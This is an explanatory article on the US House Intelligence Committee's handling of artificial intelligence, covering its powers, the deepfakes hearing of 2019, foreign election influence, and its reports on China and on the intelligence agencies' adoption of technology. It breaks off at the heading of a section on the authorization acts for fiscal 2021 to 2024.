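# The US House Intelligence Committee and Artificial Intelligence

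## What the committee is and how it can act on AI

The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence (HPSCI) oversees US intelligence agencies for the House of Representatives. Each year it writes the House version of the intelligence authorization act, which authorizes intelligence spending and sets rules for the agencies. Its counterpart is the Senate Intelligence Committee. HPSCI has worked on artificial intelligence since 2018, when some of its members began to worry about forged video. It now also deals with the agencies' use of AI and with foreign attempts to steal the technology.

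The House created the committee in July 1977, a year after the Senate created its own. Until then, a handful of members on the Armed Services and Appropriations committees had overseen the intelligence agencies, loosely and mostly in private. In 1975 and 1976, two temporary investigations led by Senator Frank Church and Representative Otis Pike exposed assassination plots, the opening of Americans' mail and spying on domestic political groups. Both chambers concluded that they needed permanent committees whose members could read classified material and follow a matter from one year to the next.

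The committee oversees 18 agencies, together called the intelligence community. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), which coordinates the rest, and the CIA are independent of any department. Nine belong to the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. The other seven are the FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration, the Coast Guard, and offices in the departments of State, Treasury, Energy and Homeland Security. The committee shares oversight of the military agencies with the House Armed Services Committee.

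### Members and leaders

The Speaker appoints every member of the House Intelligence Committee, by custom taking the minority leader's suggestions for the minority's seats. On most other House committees, the parties fill their own seats. House rules reserve places for members of the Appropriations, Armed Services, Foreign Affairs and Judiciary committees. They also limit members to four two-year Congresses out of any six, except for the chair and the ranking member (the senior member from the minority party).

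Speakers have used this power against members of both parties. In January 2023 Kevin McCarthy refused to seat two Democrats, Adam Schiff and Eric Swalwell, although Schiff had chaired the committee until that month. Two years later Mike Johnson removed Mike Turner, a fellow Republican, as chair and appointed Rick Crawford.

| Period | Chair | Ranking member |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 to January 2019 | Devin Nunes (Republican) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) |
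| January 2019 to January 2022 | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Devin Nunes (Republican) |
| January 2022 to January 2023 | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Mike Turner (Republican) |
| Early 2023 to January 2025 | Mike Turner (Republican) | Jim Himes (Democrat) |
| January 2025 to January 2027 | Rick Crawford (Republican) | Jim Himes (Democrat) |
| From January 2027 | Jim Himes (Democrat), expected | A Republican |

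The last row follows from the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, in which Democrats won both chambers. Himes will take the chair in January, according to *House Democrats to investigate Trump's handling of US spy agencies* (2026), a Straits Times article that carried his interview with Reuters. Democrats will gain subpoena power when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, as Hendrix and Jackson (2026) note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. Speaker-designate Hakeem Jeffries will then appoint members to the committee, which lost three in the elections, as Bullis (2026) reported in *House intelligence and national security hawks suffer major losses*.

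Himes told Reuters that the committee would investigate the firing of intelligence officers, covert work overseas and the administration's dealings with defense and intelligence contractors. The contractor investigation could include AI companies that sell to the agencies, though Himes did not name any.

### Limits on its power

The committee authorizes spending, but the Appropriations committees provide the money. It cannot veto an operation. By law the President must keep the two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, but for the most sensitive covert actions the President may tell only eight congressional leaders, four of whom are the chairs and ranking members of the two committees. The House committee also has no say in who runs the agencies, because the Senate holds the confirmation hearings. DiMolfetta (2026) pointed to this difference in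 *Dem lawmakers vow inquest into CISA cuts, intel policy* when describing what each chamber's Democrats could do after the election.

The committee has even less authority over private AI companies. It cannot license a model, fine a developer, or order a company to test a system or guard its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Congress could impose such duties by law, but a bill covering the whole industry would go mainly to other House committees, such as Energy and Commerce. The Foreign Affairs Committee handles export controls on AI chips. The Intelligence Committee can write rules for the intelligence agencies, including what they may buy and what they may run on their computers, and those rules affect the companies that supply them.

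The committee can also question witnesses. House rules let it subpoena private people and documents, but enforcement is slow. If a witness defies a subpoena, the full House has to vote for contempt. The Justice Department then decides whether to prosecute, or the House goes to court itself. Committees therefore prefer witnesses to appear voluntarily and use the subpoena as a threat.

In late 2026, lawmakers wanted to know whether chips from Nvidia, which designs the leading chips for training AI models, had reached China illegally. They also wanted to know about a relationship between Jensen Huang, its chief executive, and a woman suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Republicans threatened a subpoena, and Huang then agreed to testify in private, according to CBS News' *Ex-Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang agrees to testify as Congress raises concerns*. On 17 November, Crawford and two other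 chairmen announced in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Jensen Huang and Nvidia Agree to Appear Before Congress* (2026) that Huang and Nvidia's general counsel would sit for transcribed interviews with the Foreign Affairs Committee, the select committee on China, and the Intelligence Committee.

The third of those interviews fell through. *House Democrats fume as GOP cuts Intelligence Committee out of Jensen Huang briefing* (Solender and Curi, 2026) reported on 30 November that Republicans had dropped the Intelligence Committee, and Democratic sources said their party had no part in the decision. Foreign Affairs and the China committee questioned Huang for 12 hours the next day. The Intelligence Committee, which oversees counterintelligence, the work of detecting and stopping foreign spying, therefore had no formal part in an interview about a suspected foreign spy. Huang said that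 Nvidia had complied with export law and had not knowingly diverted chips to China, but he repeatedly declined to answer other questions, saying he did not know or remember, according to the Associated Press' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated* (2026). He then returned to the Capitol to meet Himes separately, which angered the Republican chairman, according to the headline of CBS News' *Nvidia's Huang meets with top Democrat on House Intelligence Committee*.

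An invitation to testify is weaker than any of these powers because the invitee can decline. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on Nvidia CEO's Private Dinner with Republican Senators* that Huang had declined to testify at a public Senate hearing on AI in June 2026.

### Its tools, and how much of them the public can see

The authorization act is the committee's main source of influence, because the National Security Act lets agencies spend money on an intelligence activity only if Congress has specifically authorized it. However, for fiscal years 2006 to 2009 no intelligence authorization act became law (Congress passed one for 2008, but President George W. Bush vetoed it), and a sentence in the appropriations laws provided the authorization instead. When an act does pass, its text is public, so anyone can read policy provisions such as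 a ban, a new office or a deadline in full.

The public text of the annual intelligence act contains little information about money. One sentence in the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, which contains that year's intelligence act, authorizes funds for all the federal government's intelligence activities. The amounts are in a secret Schedule of Authorizations, which goes to the President and to the Appropriations committees of both chambers. The President may not publish any of it, with narrow exceptions such as the yearly budget total, which another law requires the government to disclose. Two sums are public, $514 million for the CIA's retirement fund and $678,853,000 for the DNI's management account, but the management account also has an additional secret amount.

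The schedule is part of what members call the classified annex, the secret part of the committee's work on the act, which contains the budget figures and detailed directions to the agencies. Any House member can ask to read the annex in the committee's secure rooms, but the public cannot see it, and it may well contain much of what the committee does about AI. For instance, the summary of the committee's fiscal 2027 bill promises "significantly" more money for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* points out that the unclassified bill has no further detail on that funding, so the public can't tell how large the increase would be.

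The committee can also act through required reports and briefings, and the fiscal 2026 act contains many of them. Each agency had 180 days to estimate what it would cost to bring its secure rooms up to standard, and several must survey their analysts every year for two years about bias and political pressure. These reports go to the intelligence committees and sometimes to a few others. The sections that create those two duties don't require public versions, so the information that becomes public tends to come from members. Himes told Reuters, as The Straits Times relayed, that he had read a survey, required by law, showing that the intelligence workforce had begun in 2025 to "feel very real political pressure". He also said he was trying to get other internal reporting declassified.

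The committee itself has incomplete information about the intelligence agencies. Federal News Network reported that the committee, in its fiscal 2027 bill, complained of a "significant" amount of intelligence funding that agencies had not documented in the budget papers they send to Congress. Only one of the 18 agencies has ever passed a financial audit cleanly. The committee has also been cutting reports that it considers a burden on the agencies, which saves staff time but leaves less information for anyone to ask about later.

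Most of the committee's hearings are closed, and so are its markups, the sessions in which members amend a bill and vote on it. The committee usually releases an unclassified text of the bill after a markup. It holds a regular open hearing on worldwide threats, where agency heads present the intelligence community's annual threat assessment, and has held occasional open hearings on a single subject, such as the June 2019 hearing on deepfakes. At open hearings, officials often defer sensitive answers to a closed session later the same day.

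Members' letters are not binding, and a minority member can send one as easily as the chair can. Some members publish their letters. Other letters become public only when a reporter obtains a copy, as happened with one that Himes sent to a defense-industry group in September 2026. It promised scrutiny of "nakedly corrupt dealings" between the administration and business. The Wall Street Journal reviewed the letter, and Political Wire's *Top House Democrat Vows Probe of Intel Contractors* (2026) quotes it from the Journal. The number of letters that stay private is unknown.

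The committee publishes a report with each authorization bill that explains the bill section by section, and it occasionally publishes a report on an investigation. To release classified material against the President's wishes, the committee must first vote and give the President five days to object. If the President objects, the full House decides.

### From bill to law: the fiscal 2026 act

Crawford introduced H.R. 5167, the House's intelligence authorization bill for fiscal 2026, on 8 September 2025, and the committee approved it on 10 September. The House Intelligence Committee's statement that day put counterintelligence reform first among the bill's measures and gave AI one line, about quicker use and better security. Crawford said that past acts had "often been a rubber stamp" for the agencies. The committee replaced the bill's entire text before formally reporting it to the House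 on 28 November. The reported version is the U.S. Congress' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025).

The Senate Intelligence Committee had its own bill, S. 2342. Negotiators reconciled it with the House bill and put the result into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defense policy law, as Division F. Congress often attaches intelligence bills to the NDAA because the NDAA reliably passes. The NDAA became Public Law 119-60 on 18 December, twenty days after the House committee reported its bill. Under section 6003, an explanatory statement that the two intelligence chairmen put in the Congressional Record has the same effect as one from a conference committee, the formal panel that settles differences between the chambers. The negotiations over the text are not public.

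Much of the House bill did not become law. Its counterintelligence reform would have created a national center whose director could give every intelligence agency orders on counterintelligence, but no such center appears in the law's table of contents. The House's title on open-source intelligence, meaning intelligence drawn from public information, is also missing, and the committee tried again with similar provisions in its fiscal 2027 bill. The law does require the FBI to notify Congress when it opens a counterintelligence investigation of a candidate or federal officeholder, as the House bill proposed.

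On AI the picture is mixed, as a comparison of section headings makes plain. DeepSeek, in the first row, is a Chinese AI company.

| Subject | House bill as reported | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on DeepSeek on the agencies' systems | Section 405 | Section 6604, same heading |
| Measures of how well agencies adopt technology | Section 410 | Section 6621, same heading |
| AI security | Section 411, a "playbook" | Section 6601, "guidance" |
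| Use of classified data to train AI models | Section 408 | No matching heading |
| Faster review of AI tools before deployment | Section 409 | No matching heading |
| How the agencies develop and use AI | No matching heading | Section 6602 |
| AI policies for public models hosted on classified systems | No matching heading | Section 6603 |

Sections 6602 and 6603 probably came from the Senate's bill or the negotiations. Headings alone cannot prove this, since drafters rename and merge sections, and parts of the House's sections 408 or 409 could have ended up in 6602. The DeepSeek ban has an identical heading in the House bill, but both chambers may have been carrying the same text, so the ban was not necessarily the House's idea. The bill the House committee reported in November is therefore a better guide to what it wanted on AI than the law, which is good evidence of what the two committees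 could agree on.

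## Deepfakes and election influence, 2018 to 2024

The committee's work on AI began with deepfakes, which are video, audio or images made or altered with machine learning to show something that did not happen. The word started as the pseudonym of a programmer who made such videos, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers Want the Intel Community's Plan for Dealing with Fake Videos* (2018).

The face-swapping programs of 2018 trained a neural network on many pictures of two people. The network learned to reduce a face to its pose and expression, and then to redraw either person from that information. To make a fake, a user fed in video of one person and had the program redraw each frame with the other person's face. The faces often blinked unnaturally or never blinked, because the programs learned from still photographs. FedScoop's *Congress wants the Intelligence Community to weigh in on how to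 counter* described a detection method that relied on this flaw.

Another technique, the generative adversarial network, dates from 2014. One network produces images while a second tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. David Doermann, a computer scientist, ran the media forensics program at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, until 2018. In his *Statement for the Record* (2019), he told the committee that such methods had automated work that used to take experts days or weeks, and that a high school student with free software and a desktop graphics card could make a high-quality fake overnight.

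### The 2018 letter

On 13 September 2018, three House members wrote to Dan Coats, the Director of National Intelligence, to ask what the intelligence agencies knew about deepfakes. They were Adam Schiff, the committee's ranking member, and two Florida representatives, Democrat Stephanie Murphy and Republican Carlos Curbelo. Murphy and Curbelo did not sit on the committee, so the letter was not a committee document. Senators had already raised the subject at hearings that year, and Vice's *Lawmakers Demand Intelligence Community Release a Report on Deepfakes* mentions Marco Rubio, Mark Warner and Angus King.

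The three lawmakers feared that forgers would use the technology for blackmail and that foreign or domestic groups would use it to spread misinformation. More broadly, they worried that people might stop trusting recordings as "objective depictions of reality", as quoted in *U.S. Lawmakers Sound Alarm Over the Threat of ‘Deep Fakes’* (Vanian, 2018).

They asked Coats for a report, with an unclassified version for the public, by 14 December. They wanted it to cover how foreign governments could use deepfakes, any cases where they had already done so, possible countermeasures, and what Congress should do. The deadline fell five weeks after the midterm elections. An aide to Schiff told CyberScoop that the request "wasn't pegged to the election" and that a substantial review would take time.

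Coats does not appear to have published a reply. In January 2019 he warned Congress in that year's threat assessment that adversaries would probably try to use deepfakes, as The Hill's *House Intel to take first major deep dive into threat of deepfakes* noted. This was a prediction, whereas the letter was a request for known cases and a list of countermeasures. Six months later Murphy tried to require much the same report by law, which suggests that she had not received it.

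### The June 2019 hearing

As chairman, Schiff held an open hearing on deepfakes on 13 June 2019. Three weeks earlier, a video of Nancy Pelosi, then the Speaker, had spread across Facebook, slowed down so that she seemed to slur her words. Schiff said it drew millions of views in 48 hours, according to the hearing transcript, *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"* (House Intelligence Committee, 2019). Making it had not required AI, and Schiff noted that some people called it a "cheapfake". YouTube deleted the video, while Facebook labeled it false and limited its spread.

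Schiff's concern went back to 2016, when Russia stole and leaked Democrats' documents. He had feared that Russia would mix in forgeries, which the victims could hardly have disproved. He now imagined a foreign state faking a video of a candidate taking a bribe, a hacker inventing a private conversation between two world leaders, or a troll farm flooding social media with machine-written news. He argued that exposing a fake would not undo the harm, because viewers may keep a bad impression of someone even after learning the truth. Liars would also benefit, since they could dismiss a genuine recording as a forgery. Danielle Citron, a law professor who testified that day, had named this the "liar's dividend" in an article with Bobby Chesney. Schiff wanted the platforms to write their policies before the 2020 election.

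He also played examples for the members. In one, a journalist's cloned voice fooled his mother. Another showed four portraits of people who did not exist, as a test of whether viewers could tell which were real.

Devin Nunes, the ranking member, said he shared the concern and added "fake news, fake dossiers, and everything else that we have in politics". His opening statement lasted a few sentences, and he made his main argument later, when the discussion turned to who would decide what to remove.

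### Could anyone detect the fakes?

Doermann said he could tell with high confidence, in 15 or 20 minutes, whether a single video was fake, but nobody could do that for everything people post online. Existing detectors worked only on the output of particular programs, and they relied on traces in the file that forgers, focused on fooling the eye, had not yet tried to hide. Compressing a video could destroy some of those traces. Schiff asked whether experts would one day be able to offer only a probability that a recording was forged. Doermann thought so, and he expected some cases to end like a trial with an expert on each side and no way to settle the matter.

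He wanted platforms to run detection software before a video spread, and to delay posts briefly, as broadcasters do with live television. He also wanted warning labels, and tools that reporters and ordinary users could run. He did not expect detection to solve the problem. At best, he said, fakes might become like spam, a permanent but manageable problem.

Jim Himes, then a member of the majority, raised a problem closer to the committee's own job. Clint Watts, a disinformation researcher at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, had suggested that the government respond to false rumors of an attack on a US base by turning on its cameras to show that nothing is happening. Himes pointed out that someone could fake the camera feed as well. Intelligence agencies rely on video and photographs, and they might not be able to trust their own. Watts answered that a digital signature could record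 when and where a camera took its pictures, but said the technology was "not quite there yet". The hearing soon returned to social media, which the committee does not oversee.

Jack Clark, then policy director of OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, wanted the government to measure the technology's progress. Researchers published their methods and code openly, so officials could have tracked the improvement for years and forecast what was coming. He also called for public education, more money for detection research, and companies to share tools and warnings as they do in cybersecurity. He said AI developers needed to think harder about how they released their work. He saw AI as "an accelerant" of an old problem rather than its cause.

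Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, asked whether the programs that make deepfakes should be open to anyone. Doermann said they should, because adversaries would get them anyway and because the public needed to learn from them. Stewart accepted the first reason "with some hesitation".

### Who should take them down?

Citron first described the case of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub, which was unrelated to elections. In April 2018, after Ayyub published an article that angered many readers, people circulated a fake sex video of her, along with her home address and rape threats. She stopped working and stayed off online platforms for months. Citron said a victim in the United States would have had few remedies, because suing is expensive, the culprit may be impossible to find, and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

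She proposed to keep that protection only for platforms with reasonable practices for moderating content. Courts would judge a company's overall approach rather than its handling of a single video. She was also drafting a narrow criminal law against harmful impersonation, though she expected any law to play a modest part. When Schiff asked about the Pelosi video, she said Facebook should have taken it down.

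Nunes objected that a filter reflects the bias of whoever builds it. He said that platforms mostly banned conservatives, and that they removed the Pelosi video while leaving up doctored videos of Republicans. He told Citron that he mostly agreed with her but did not see how to put her idea into practice. He argued that either the platforms were an open public square, which made filtering very hard, or somebody had to choose what to filter. He added that a legal test of "reasonable" practices would depend on who defined the word. Citron replied that courts define reasonableness all the time in negligence cases. She also said that Congress had passed Section 230 to encourage companies to filter, so it had never envisaged an unfiltered square.

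Her reply addressed the legal standard better than the bias. A court can decide whether a company has a sensible process, but the company's staff would still make thousands of decisions that no court would review. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, later asked whether any standard could avoid favoring one party. Clark suggested open technical tests, developed mainly by academics, for whether a video is synthetic. Such tests could make labeling somewhat less political, but they could not determine what to remove, since satire can be synthetic and, as the Pelosi video had shown, a misleading clip can be made without AI.

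Himes also criticized the proposal, but out of concern for satire rather than the distrust of the companies that Nunes had expressed. Both doubted that anyone could write a safe rule for removal. Himes called Citron's view of the Pelosi video "one of the more scary things I have heard this morning", and saw a great difference between a Russian agency posting such a clip and *Mad* magazine doing so as a joke. After the hearing, the Office of Congressman Himes (2019) released a statement in which he asked the government to respond to malicious AI content without infringing free speech.

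Rick Crawford, who would become chairman in 2025, asked about a deepfake that two British artists and an Israeli company had just made of Mark Zuckerberg boasting that he could control the future. Citron, Clark and Watts all thought Facebook was right to leave the video up, and Citron called it satire. Crawford also asked whether amateurs would eventually be able to buy such technology off the shelf, and Clark said they already could.

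Citron thought that the creator of a fake should have to label it, much as campaigns must put their names on political advertisements. Denny Heck, a Washington Democrat, asked how that requirement could bind creators abroad. She conceded that it could not, which left the platforms and the government to deal with foreign fakes.

Watts expected Russia to keep acquiring the technology and thought China might overtake it. He worried that fake videos could set off violence near US embassies and bases, and that fakes could show voting systems failing on election day in 2020. He wanted officials to have a response ready for the election fakes. But he told the committee that the greatest threat might come from companies, political groups and public relations firms inside the United States.

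Watts asked Congress to bar US officials and agencies from making and distributing fakes. He said platforms should send any suddenly popular post to human reviewers, and the intelligence agencies should track who could make deepfakes and who was paying them. Schiff gave the example of Russia releasing a deepfake of Joe Biden. Watts said he would refute it first, then consider a cyberattack on those responsible and sanctions on the individuals involved. He thought sanctions might persuade talented hackers and propagandists to work elsewhere.

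### What Congress enacted

Congress did not pass Citron's proposed change to Section 230, which would have gone to other committees. Instead, the intelligence authorization act for fiscal 2018 to 2020 required a report, notices to the intelligence committees and a prize. President Trump signed it on 20 December 2019 as part of that year's NDAA, Public Law 116-92. It was the first federal law on deepfakes, according to WilmerHale's *First Federal Legislation on Deepfakes Signed Into Law* (2019).

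| Provision | Duty | Deadline or sum | What is known of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 5709, report | The DNI reports on foreign deepfakes | 180 days, then yearly updates | No public copy known; Congress repealed the updates in 2022 |
| Section 5709, notices | The DNI tells the intelligence committees of foreign deepfakes aimed at US elections or politics | Each time, with no set number of days | Still in force; any notices are not public |
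| Section 5724, prize | The DNI runs a competition for automatic detection tools | Up to $5 million in total | No known award |

Murphy and Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, proposed the report and the notices in a floor amendment to the committee's bill (House Rules Committee, *Providing for Consideration of the Bill (H.R. 3494)*, 2019). Neither was on the committee. The House adopted the amendment on 16 July 2019 and passed the bill 397 to 31 the next day. Murphy's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 116–22* (2019) is almost word for word what became section 5709.

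The committee probably wrote the prize provision. Murphy's amendment takes its definition of "machine-manipulated media" from section 707 of the committee's bill, and the enacted version takes the same definition from section 5724, the prize section, so section 707 was most likely an earlier version of the prize provision. The Senate may have had similar language, though, and the two chambers' joint explanation in the Congressional Record (2019) does not credit either chamber.

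The report was due on 17 June 2020. John Ratcliffe, who had attended the 2019 hearing as a member of the committee, had become DNI three weeks earlier. The law required the DNI to assess what China and Russia could do, how quickly and accurately US agencies could spot a fake, and which offices should lead. The report had to be unclassified, apart from an optional classified annex, but the law did not require anyone to publish it. Rob Miller requested a copy from the DNI's office under the Freedom of Information Act, and an answer was due by January 2023. The office told him that about 575 requests were ahead of his, and his request was still pending in its last public record. It is not clear that the report was ever delivered.

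Congress repealed the yearly updates on 23 December 2022, about three weeks after OpenAI's release of ChatGPT made convincing machine-written text widely available. The U.S. Code's *Report on deepfake technology, foreign weaponization of deepfakes, and related notifications* still requires the DNI to give notice when there is credible information that a foreign entity has tried or will try to use a deepfake against US elections or politics, but only if the DNI can attribute the campaign to a foreign government, group or person. A deepfake of unknown origin triggers no notice, although Schiff had warned at the hearing that attribution would be "a constant challenge".

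Section 6507 of the same act partly fills that gap. It requires the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security to brief Congress within 14 days of concluding, with at least moderate confidence, that a significant foreign campaign is trying to influence a federal election. The campaign need not use AI, but the requirement also depends on knowing that the source is foreign.

Federal News Network reported that the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, was to run the prize. The act allowed but did not require the Director of National Intelligence to award the money.

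### The 2024 election

Foreign states made little use of deepfakes in the 2020 election, which had worried Schiff. People linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency did run a fake news site, Peace Data, whose invented editors had computer-generated faces. By 2024 ordinary people could clone a voice or generate a realistic photograph within minutes, so that year is a better test of the 2019 warnings.

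Six weeks before the vote, officials from the DNI's office told reporters that Russia had produced more AI content about the election than any other country, in text, images, audio and video. Iran had used AI to write social media posts and fake news articles in English and Spanish. China had used it to inflame arguments over issues such as immigration and drugs, but not to change the election result. The officials judged that AI had sped up foreign influence operations without transforming them, much as Clark had told the committee five years earlier. To achieve more, they said, a foreign state would have to evade the safeguards in commercial tools without being caught, build advanced models of its own, and get the content to the right people, and foreign governments were behind on all three.

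Some of the most prominent Russian fakes were staged. Operatives filmed a woman who falsely claimed that Kamala Harris had injured her in a hit-and-run. In late October, a video appeared to show someone in Pennsylvania tearing up ballots marked for Donald Trump, and federal agencies blamed Russia for it a day later. They soon also blamed Russia for a video of a supposed Haitian immigrant who claimed to have voted illegally in Georgia. Watts had been right to expect fakes about voting itself, and the government responded as quickly as he had hoped, but the forgers had mostly filmed actors.

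He had also been right to look for threats at home. Perhaps the best-known deepfake of the campaign was a January 2024 robocall, commissioned by an American political consultant, that used a clone of Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in New Hampshire's primary.

The intelligence agencies do not estimate how foreign operations affect votes, so the evidence on impact comes mainly from companies. OpenAI reported in October 2024 that the election-related operations it had caught using its models had not attracted large audiences. Meta said after the election that AI content made up less than 1% of the political misinformation its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections. Both companies could count only what they found, and machine-written text is especially hard to find. Still, a deepfake that changed many minds in the way Schiff described would have had to reach millions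 of people, and someone would probably have noticed it.

In *Addressing the Role of Deepfake Technology in Foreign Interference in U.S. Elections*, Leis (2025) argued that gaps in US policy still made it too easy for foreign adversaries to use deepfakes in elections. Leis recommended disclosure rules, investment in detection and better media education, all of which witnesses had proposed to the committee in 2019.

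The committee has little public record on the 2024 election. In March Turner and Himes, by then its leaders, held the usual open hearing on worldwide threats, but the committee appears to have held no open hearing on the election itself. The Senate Intelligence Committee held two. In May it questioned Avril Haines, then the DNI, and other officials about foreign threats to the vote, and in September it questioned executives from Google, Meta and Microsoft. Turner told CNN in April that some of his colleagues had repeated Russian messages on the House floor. The House committee may have done much more in closed session, where it would also have received any deepfake notices that the DNI sent under the 2019 law.

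## Competition with China and the agencies' adoption of AI, 2019 to 2024

In May 2019, a month before its hearing on deepfakes, the committee began reviewing how well the intelligence agencies understood China. Adam Schiff had ordered the review soon after becoming chairman, according to the committee's *Fact Sheet* (2020). The committee believed the agencies had lost some of their ability to follow a powerful rival state, partly because they had focused on terrorism and the Middle East since 2001.

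### The China Deep Dive

To review the agencies' work on China, committee staff from both parties interviewed intelligence officers for hundreds of hours, read thousands of assessments and visited facilities at more than a dozen agencies. They also asked officials in several departments what they thought of the intelligence they received. The resulting classified report covers each agency in turn, from planning and collection to feedback from readers. In September 2020 the committee released a 37-page public version, *The China Deep Dive*, with 23 findings and 36 recommendations. The committee kept more than 100 other recommendations secret.

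The committee's main finding was that the agencies had "not sufficiently adapted" to China's rise or to threats such as pandemics, and that the United States would fail to compete unless it moved resources. It also found them struggling with the growing supply of commercial data. The agencies restricted some intelligence so tightly that policymakers could not form a common view of China's intentions. The committee wanted more analysis for departments such as Commerce and Treasury, which had never been the agencies' main customers.

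On Chinese AI, the committee wrote that US leadership was "no longer assured". It described algorithms that picked out people to detain in Xinjiang, and Chinese companies that had sold AI surveillance products to more than 60 countries. The footnotes for this passage cite newspapers, magazines and groups such as Human Rights Watch, so the public version does not show what the agencies knew about Chinese AI.

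The committee's one finding about the agencies' own use of AI was that the technology would be essential to national security and that failing to modernize carried "a high degree of strategic risk". Its one recommendation on the subject was that the DNI's office identify uses of AI that several agencies had in common, then use its budget powers to pool their spending, expertise and data. Other recommendations would have helped indirectly, by having agencies hire more technologists, let them specialize without harming their chances of promotion, and move successful experiments from temporary funding into regular budgets.

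More than half of the public findings are missing some text, and the last is blank. One reads "There is [gap] familiarity and expertise on China issues", where the missing word is presumably negative. The finding and the recommendation on AI are both complete.

The committee approved the report by voice vote, according to its press release, reproduced on the website beSpacific. A voice vote does not record how each member voted, but the public version of the report contains no dissent, and Sewell (2020) described it as bipartisan in *U.S. Intelligence Community Ill-Prepared to Respond to China, Bipartisan House Report Finds*.

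### The technology subcommittee

When Democrats took control of the House in 2019, they reorganized the committee's subcommittees and created one on Strategic Technologies and Advanced Research (STAR). An archived congressional page, *Committee Assignments*, lists AI, computing and satellites among STAR's subjects. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that the committee no longer had a separate subcommittee for the NSA and cybersecurity.

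Jim Himes became the subcommittee's chairman, his first chairmanship in the House. He told Westfair Online, a business news site in his home region, that in national security "if we're not thinking at least 10 years down the road, we've already lost". The ranking member was Chris Stewart, the Utah Republican who had questioned witnesses at the deepfakes hearing. Both kept their posts in the next Congress, according to Wikipedia's *United States House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence*. After Republicans won the House in 2022, the subcommittee no longer existed, and the committee again had one for the NSA and cyber matters.

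STAR spent 18 months studying how the intelligence agencies develop and adopt technology. Its members met research officials from the NSA, the CIA and DARPA, and held an open hearing on 12 February 2020. One of the four witnesses was Sinai, a former US deputy chief technology officer (Sinai, 2020). On 6 October, about a week after the China report, Himes released the results in the House Intelligence Committee's *Rightly Scaled, Carefully Open, Infinitely Agile*.

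The full committee approved this report by voice vote too, according to the Office of Rep. Jim Himes (2020), but Republicans attached a protest. They wrote that Democrats had left them out of defining the study and planning the research, and that Stewart first learned of the report when someone handed it to him at the end of a committee meeting. They also wanted a discussion of how China steals intellectual property. The Democrats had warned in the conclusion that the most powerful AI would be "easy to copy, trade, or steal", but made no recommendation for preventing theft. The Republicans did not object to any of the report's proposals and agreed that it had identified areas for improvement.

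### Why the agencies were slow to adopt technology

The subcommittee took its diagnosis from Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who had told Congress in 2018 that the Pentagon had an "innovation adoption problem". Useful technology existed, but the government's rules and habits kept it from the people who needed it.

Hiring was one obstacle to adopting AI. The agencies could not match private salaries for AI specialists, and they hired only US citizens, although more than half of the people with doctorates working in computer science and mathematics in the United States were born abroad. Candidates also had to wait for a security clearance. The subcommittee wrote that this had until recently taken two years on average. That is hard to reconcile with its own figures for Top Secret clearances, which had fallen from an average of 411 days to 79. The backlog had also shrunk,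 from 725,000 cases to 205,000 in July 2020.

STAR proposed that recruits start on unclassified work while they waited for a clearance, and that the agencies review which jobs needed one. It wanted fellowships for science graduates who did not plan a career in government. It proposed no new hiring powers because it thought the agencies underused the ones they had.

Some agencies also struggled to move old systems and files to the cloud, even as the agencies collected more information every year. The subcommittee thought outdated ways of writing software made it harder to manage the data and develop AI. In a traditional government project, a contractor might work for years from a fixed list of requirements, whereas commercial developers release a small piece, see how people use it, and revise it.

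The subcommittee's model was Kessel Run, an Air Force unit founded in 2017, where engineers from the software company Pivotal worked alongside airmen. The unit automated its tests for bugs and security flaws, so it could update programs several times a day instead of every few months. Its first project cost an estimated $2.2 million and saved several million dollars a week. These results are better evidence about the Pentagon than about the intelligence agencies, which the subcommittee thought had a milder version of the problem. The subcommittee gave no comparable figures for the agencies. It recommended a trial in which they would automatically measure how well their software projects followed modern practice.

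The procurement process kept many companies from supplying the agencies. A new supplier had to understand federal contracts and export controls, and often needed staff with high-level clearances. The law allowed more flexible agreements under other transaction authority, which dates from the space race, but lawyers and contracting officials often avoided them because they did not know them well.

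The subcommittee blamed Congress too. Lawmakers provide separate money for research and for maintenance, and some of it expires at the end of the year. This system suits ships better than software, which developers keep changing. STAR wanted a single budget category for software. It also thought Congress punished failed projects so harshly that officials avoided risky research.

Some technology companies were reluctant to work with the agencies. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and Google withdrew. STAR recommended that the three most senior officials at each agency hold at least one private meeting a month with leaders from industry or universities. It also proposed an Intelligence Innovation Board of outside experts, modeled on one at the Pentagon, and more use of In-Q-Tel, the nonprofit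 through which the agencies invest in startups. Nearly 70% of In-Q-Tel's investments had produced something that an agency tested in the field.

### Himes's case for rules

The report discussed AI mainly in a chapter on international norms. The subcommittee worried about bias, human control, and whether anyone could audit an AI system's decisions. It cited the ethics principles that the DNI's office had issued for the intelligence agencies earlier in 2020, but proposed no binding limits on the agencies' use of AI.

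The subcommittee wanted the United States to lead in writing international rules for AI and to look for common ground with China and Russia. It argued that technological races "rarely stay 'won' for long". The United States built the first atomic bomb, and the Soviet Union tested its own four years later. A country that expects its rivals to catch up therefore has a reason to agree on rules while it is still ahead. The subcommittee did not name a rule that China might accept or explain how to verify China's compliance.

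Himes presented the recommendations at a CSIS webinar on 15 October 2020. He wanted the agencies to adopt AI faster and the government to negotiate limits on its use. In the report's preface, he promised to "poke, prod, and press" for the recommendations.

### AI in the authorization acts for fiscal 2021 to 2024

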